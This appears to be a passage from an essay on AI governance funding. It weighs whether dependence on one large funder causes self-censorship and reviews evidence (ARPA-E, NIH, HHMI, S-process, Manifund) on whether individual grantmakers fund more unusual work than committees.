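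But those complaints were mostly about service. A survey of AI governance would also have to ask whether people had dropped a topic, softened a conclusion or withheld a criticism because of how a funder might react. It should also record how much of each organisation's budget came from its largest donor. If holding back were equally common at organisations that got 10% and 90% of their money from one source, dependence would probably not be the cause.

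Non-response would matter a great deal, because the most frightened grantees might not reply. Suppose 66% responded and 20% of them admitted to holding back. The true share could be anywhere from

0.66 × 0.20 = 13%, if none of the others held back, to

0.13 + 0.34 = 47%, if all of them did.

Coefficient Giving could reduce a different problem, grantees' guesswork about why applicants are rejected, by reporting how often it turns them down for each reason. This could reassure people who wrongly think that criticism is dangerous, but it could also show those who are right more precisely what to avoid. The figures would not cover proposals that people were too afraid to submit.

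The growth of AI safety funding in 2026 makes a third test possible. Researchers could compare what organisations published before and after they gained a second large donor, using organisations that still depended on Coefficient Giving as a control group. Suppose the share of papers disputing the main funder's stated views rose from 10% to 18% in the first group, and from 10% to 13% in the second. The estimated effect of the new money would be

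(18 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 5 percentage points.

Organisations that attract a second donor may already be bolder than the rest, so the comparison should match them with single-funder organisations whose earlier work was similar. They may also shift towards the new donor's favourite topics, which could be mistaken for independence.

Good Ventures relaxed its limits on right-of-centre policy work in October 2025, which created another opportunity to test whether grantees hold back. Habryka had argued that groups dependent on its money would avoid engaging with conservatives, while Muehlhauser said that many grantees already engaged with them. If Habryka was right, the groups that relied most on Good Ventures should have increased this work more than similar groups with other donors. Both kinds of group had reason to approach Republicans while the party controlled the government, so only a larger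 increase among the dependent groups would be evidence of self-censorship.

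## Do individual decision-makers fund more unusual work than committees?

Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving assumes that one well-informed person will back projects that a committee would reject. Nobody seems to have tested this on grants for AI governance. Researchers have tested parts of it in medicine and energy, where funders keep reviewers' scores, and papers and patents roughly show what a grant produced. The results support a modest version of the claim. Individuals choose differently when a funder hires them to take risks, but some of the preference for safer work exists before any committee meets.

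### Reviewers who score alone

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system and received 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of its faculty and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals to score for likely impact on a scale from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

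To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers worked out what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Reviewers liked a little novelty but marked down the most novel fifth of proposals. A simple linear estimate puts the gap between the least and most novel proposals at about 2.7 points, after adjusting for the author's record and other features of the proposal. (This estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from the school's own university.)

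The researchers think reviewers misjudged the unfamiliar ideas, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals really were worse. They could assign reviewers at random but not a proposal's novelty, and they had no independent measure of quality.

Each reviewer judged the work privately, without a committee, and on average the reviewers still penalised the most novel work. This is awkward for defenders of individual discretion, because replacing a panel with one of its members would stop voting from magnifying the penalty but would not remove it.

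Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. The closest proposals scored about a point lower than the most distant. The best-informed person, to whom Karnofsky wanted to defer, may therefore be the harshest judge. But reviewers who worked close to a proposal's topic also seemed better at telling good proposals from very good ones.

Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, although critics of committees usually assume that they do. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), for instance, argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging scores makes funders conservative because novel ideas seldom get consistently high ratings. A funder can empower a reviewer who champions a divisive idea, but there may be no champion if nearly everyone marks the idea down by a point or two. One medical competition can't settle this, but it suggests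 that a funder looking for disputed proposals may not find the novel ones.

### Reviewers who see other people's scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) examines how reviewers respond to other reviewers' opinions. In two medical research competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals on scales that ran to 8 or 9. After reviewers had scored a proposal, the researchers showed most of them an invented range of scores, attributed it to other experts, and let them revise their own. The invented scores contained no information about the proposal.

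Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. In the second competition, where reviewers also explained their decisions, those who had seen low scores were more likely to discuss the substance of the proposal, and often reported weaknesses that they had not counted against it before.

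Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 8 and another gives it 4, while both give a rival proposal 6. The two proposals have the same average. If the reviewers of the disputed proposal see each other's scores and react like the average participant, its new average is

(7.24 + 4.45) ÷ 2 = 5.85.

The rival now wins narrowly. The difference may be even smaller, because reviewers who began near the top of the scale could only see lower scores and those near the bottom could only see higher ones. Among reviewers who began in the middle, the average cut was 0.63 and the average rise was 0.56, which would lower the disputed proposal's score by about 0.03 points.

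So sharing scores lowers a disputed proposal's average only slightly, but it lowers the enthusiast's score more, from 8 to 7.24. A funder that wants to know whether anyone loves a proposal should record the scores before reviewers see each other's. The experiment can't show what happens when reviewers talk, because an enthusiast in a real committee can explain what the others have missed.

### Programme directors who can overrule reviewers

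The closest thing to a direct test comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government. ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a technical target, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and recommends which proposals to fund. Outside experts score every full proposal, but the directors can disregard the scores, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts their recommendations.

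Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with those that a ranking by score would have produced. Their data covered 1,216 scored proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors chose 31%. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had average scores too low to have won under a ranking. The figure would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so they agreed with the reviewers more often than chance would predict.

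When two proposals had the same average score, the directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances and a low score from another did little to reduce them, which is how a hits-based funder should choose. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score became stronger.

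The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and commercial interest. With only 165 projects, however, "about as well" covers a wide range. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, with a standard error of 7.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

−5.5 ± 1.96 × 7.6, or roughly −20 to +9 points.

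A fall of 20 points would be a serious loss, and the data don't rule it out. Projects whose lowest score was too low to win under a ranking were also 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, though this was one of 15 comparisons and may be due to chance.

Goldstein and Kearney could not see what became of the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, and that is the comparison that would show whether discretion paid off. Breakthroughs in energy also take longer than the six years they covered. Their stand-in for a committee was a mechanical ranking, which cannot argue or change its mind. (Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.)

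ARPA-E's directors also worked under unusual conditions. They would leave after a few years, so they had little reason to build a record of safe choices, and the agency encouraged risk. Permission to take risks evidently isn't enough, because staff elsewhere have had similar freedom and hardly used it. The National Science Foundation once let its staff spend up to 5% of the agency's budget on exploratory projects without the normal peer review. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about reforming research funding, they spent only about 0.6%, although an evaluation judged the programme highly successful at producing transformative results.

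### The terms of support

Defenders of bold philanthropy often cite the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed as "investigators" between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Most of the prize winners would have depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The study gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes investigators in field, earlier publications and funding.

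The Hughes investigators had more hits and more flops than the comparison group, which is the pattern hits-based giving aims for. They published 39% more papers overall and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

But panels of experts chose both the Hughes investigators and the prize winners, so the comparison isn't evidence for individual decision-makers. The two groups differed mainly in the terms of the funding they then received. Hughes appointments typically lasted five years, with a lenient first review and two more years of money for anyone who was not renewed. The institute supported people rather than projects, so investigators could drop an idea that wasn't working. Standard NIH grants ran for three to five years and paid for defined work, and the NIH was much less forgiving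 of failure.

The comparison therefore supports hands-off grantmaking and long-term general support. In AI governance, it is a better argument for the five years of funding that CSET received at the start than for letting one programme officer decide alone. Even this is uncertain, because Hughes investigators had very generous budgets and were not randomly assigned.

When Hughes investigators applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, review panels scored their applications worse than those of the prize winners, even though the investigators had stronger records. The panels may have disliked exploratory work, or the investigators may have put less effort into applying because they already had money.

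Azoulay and colleagues also describe the case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in his application but unanimously disliked the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He spent nearly all his effort on it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the results. The project went ahead because the grant let him ignore the panel's advice, not because a reviewer championed it, which is a point in favour of funders that give grantees freedom.

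### The evidence for panels

Review panels can help identify good research. Among 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations. These figures control for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the panels were doing more than rewarding well-known applicants. Their scores were also most informative among the best-rated applications, the opposite of what one would expect if panels routinely marked down the likeliest breakthroughs.

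Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores in the best fifth, and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The two results are compatible. Better scores go with better research across thousands of grants, but a panel choosing between two strong applications will often pick the wrong one. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, which would include any unorthodox work that panels missed.

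The NIH data also slightly favour discretion. About 1% of the grants had scores so poor that staff must have made an exception to fund them, and within this group, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Officials who overruled a panel seem to have had good reasons. However, they overruled panels very rarely, whereas ARPA-E's directors did so about half the time, and the results might be worse if exceptions became routine.

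Individuals and committees both have to choose between evaluators who know an area well and evaluators with no stake in it. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that NIH evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt, so seeking impartial evaluators might lower the quality of the research.

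Li's finding that NIH evaluators were biased towards their own areas seems to conflict with the medical school experiment, in which close experts were harsher. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH panels know who the applicants are and discuss them openly, while their own reviewers worked alone and did not know the authors. AI governance grantmakers also know who is applying, sometimes personally, so Li's result is probably the better guide.

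Li's balance also leaves out the narrowing of the field, which matters most to critics of concentrated funding. She measured the quality of research, and a programme officer who favours familiar work can raise the average quality of grants while narrowing the field. This narrowing may begin before anyone applies. Li told Love, a writer for Kellogg Insight, that researchers who expect bias against their field may invest less in their research and applications. In a summary of the study by the American Economic Association, she adds that students may never enter a field that looks like a club. In these cases, people can be deterred by expecting a funder to be uninterested, even if they do not fear punishment for criticising it.

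A mixed group of evaluators might reduce this problem. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs in a NASA competition for robotic arms, and argues that varied expertise helps organisations recognise promising innovations. If so, a committee's membership matters as well as its voting rule, and a single decision-maker can't supply much variety.

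### Golden tickets and lotteries

A funder can keep its panel and still fund a proposal that only one reviewer favors. It can give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to choose one proposal that it will fund whatever the others think. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given its reviewers golden tickets, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies try them.

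Giving each reviewer one ticket is more cautious than letting any reviewer approve any number of proposals. If five reviewers with one ticket each assess 100 proposals, they can fund at most five that the panel would otherwise reject. This cap limits the number of mistakes, including harmful ones. It also makes reviewers' enthusiasm more believable, because they will use their only ticket on the proposal that seems best among those the panel is about to reject. There is still little evidence on whether proposals funded this way do better than those they replace.

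Partial lotteries deal with a different problem, which is that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. A panel removes the weak applications, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for exploratory grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when a panel can't choose between proposals near the funding cutoff.

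Suppose 40 of 100 proposals pass the panel's check and there is money for ten. The proposal the panel would have ranked 30th has no chance of funding under a ranking but a 25% chance in the lottery, while the top proposal's chance falls from certainty to 25%. The funder loses little if Fang and colleagues are right that scores carry little information about strong applications, but it loses some of its best grants if scores are as informative at the top as the larger analysis suggests.

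A lottery helps an unorthodox agenda less than it might seem to, because the agenda will probably fail the panel's check and never enter the draw. A golden ticket could save it if at least one reviewer admires it.

### The S-process and regranting

Two funders in AI safety have built their procedures around individual enthusiasm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, which simulates how several people would spend a shared budget if each controlled part of it:

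1. Organisations apply once, and the donors decide roughly how much they want to give.
2. A group of recommenders reads the applications. For each organisation, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do and how this declines as the organisation receives more.
3. Software gives each recommender a notional budget, and they spend it in turns. Each person's money goes where that person's own curves show the next dollar doing the most good, given what the others have already contributed.
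4. The recommenders look at the result, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. The software then runs the simulation again.
5. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money follows each one's judgement. They can also adjust the final grants.

Suppose five recommenders each have a notional budget of $2 million, and an organisation wants $400,000. One recommender thinks it is the best application of the year, and the other four see no value in it. A majority vote would reject it by four to one. In the simulation, the recommender who favours it spends a fifth of their budget, and the organisation gets all the money it wants. An organisation that all five consider fairly good may get nothing, because each of them has something better to fund.

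As with a golden ticket, the enthusiast gives up other projects to support this one. Sceptical recommenders can't cancel the allocation within the simulation, so they have to persuade the enthusiast to redraw the curve or the donors to step in. Discussion could therefore weaken the rule's effect, since an enthusiast who discovers four zeros may well lose confidence, as reviewers did in experiments by Lane and colleagues. Lightcone Commons uses the same process and aims to run it four times a year.

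Manifund's regranting system gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets from which they each make their own grants, without using a simulation. The grants are public, and recipients can get the money within days. In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient Giving's public database lists 226 AI safety grants for that year, worth nearly 70 times as much. Regrantors can therefore help many unusual people get started, but they don't have enough money to sustain a governance institute.

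Neither funder appears to have checked whether its method leads to more unusual or more successful work than a vote would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is well placed to check, since it could use the recommenders' original curves to identify grants that only one person strongly supported, then compare them after five years with grants that everyone liked. It would also need to check how varied its recommenders are, because it hires them for their knowledge of the field.

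### From medicine and energy to AI governance

Most studies of grant outcomes count papers, citations or patents. In AI governance, a memo that persuades one official to remove a bad clause from a treaty could be the most valuable work of the year without ever being cited. Citations would be an especially misleading measure of whether the field's range of ideas had narrowed. If most researchers share the funder's premises, a paper that rejects those premises may attract few citations even if it is correct. A governance funder could therefore copy ARPA-E's procedure exactly and still not know ten years later whether its programme officers had chosen well.

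The charge that concentrated funding narrows research concerns how far a proposal departs from the funder's own view of a subject. None of these studies measures that. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how far it departed from the whole published literature.

ARPA-E's directors used their discretion only after they had set a target. The director of the battery programme could back a strange design, but an applicant who thought electric cars were the wrong goal could not expect a grant. Programme officers at Coefficient Giving have similar limits, because they choose grants after the funder has decided to work on catastrophic risk. The ARPA-E results are therefore better evidence that discretion widens the range of methods than that it widens the range of questions. They also come from a field where a failed project mostly wastes money, while a failed attempt to influence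 AI policy can do harm.

Studying how one funder should decide cannot show how many funders a field needs. Because ARPA-E's budget was fixed, its directors turned down a higher-scoring proposal for each low-scoring one they chose. The rejected applicants could apply to other parts of the Department of Energy, or to companies and universities, so ARPA-E's unusual choices probably widened the range of American energy research. If ARPA-E had been the only funder, the same choices would only have changed which kinds of research went unfunded.

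The Hughes institute was in a similar position. It spent almost $700 million a year, while the NIH, which funded mostly conventional projects, had a budget of $28.4 billion in 2007, about 40 times as much. Scientists the institute rejected could still make a career on government grants. Both cases suggest that a field benefits from having a bold funder alongside a larger, more cautious one. Coefficient Giving might be as bold as either of the bold funders in these cases, but it is also the largest funder in AI governance, and applicants it rejects have no equivalent of the NIH to turn to. None of these studies varied the number of funders, so they can't show how much a second large one would add.
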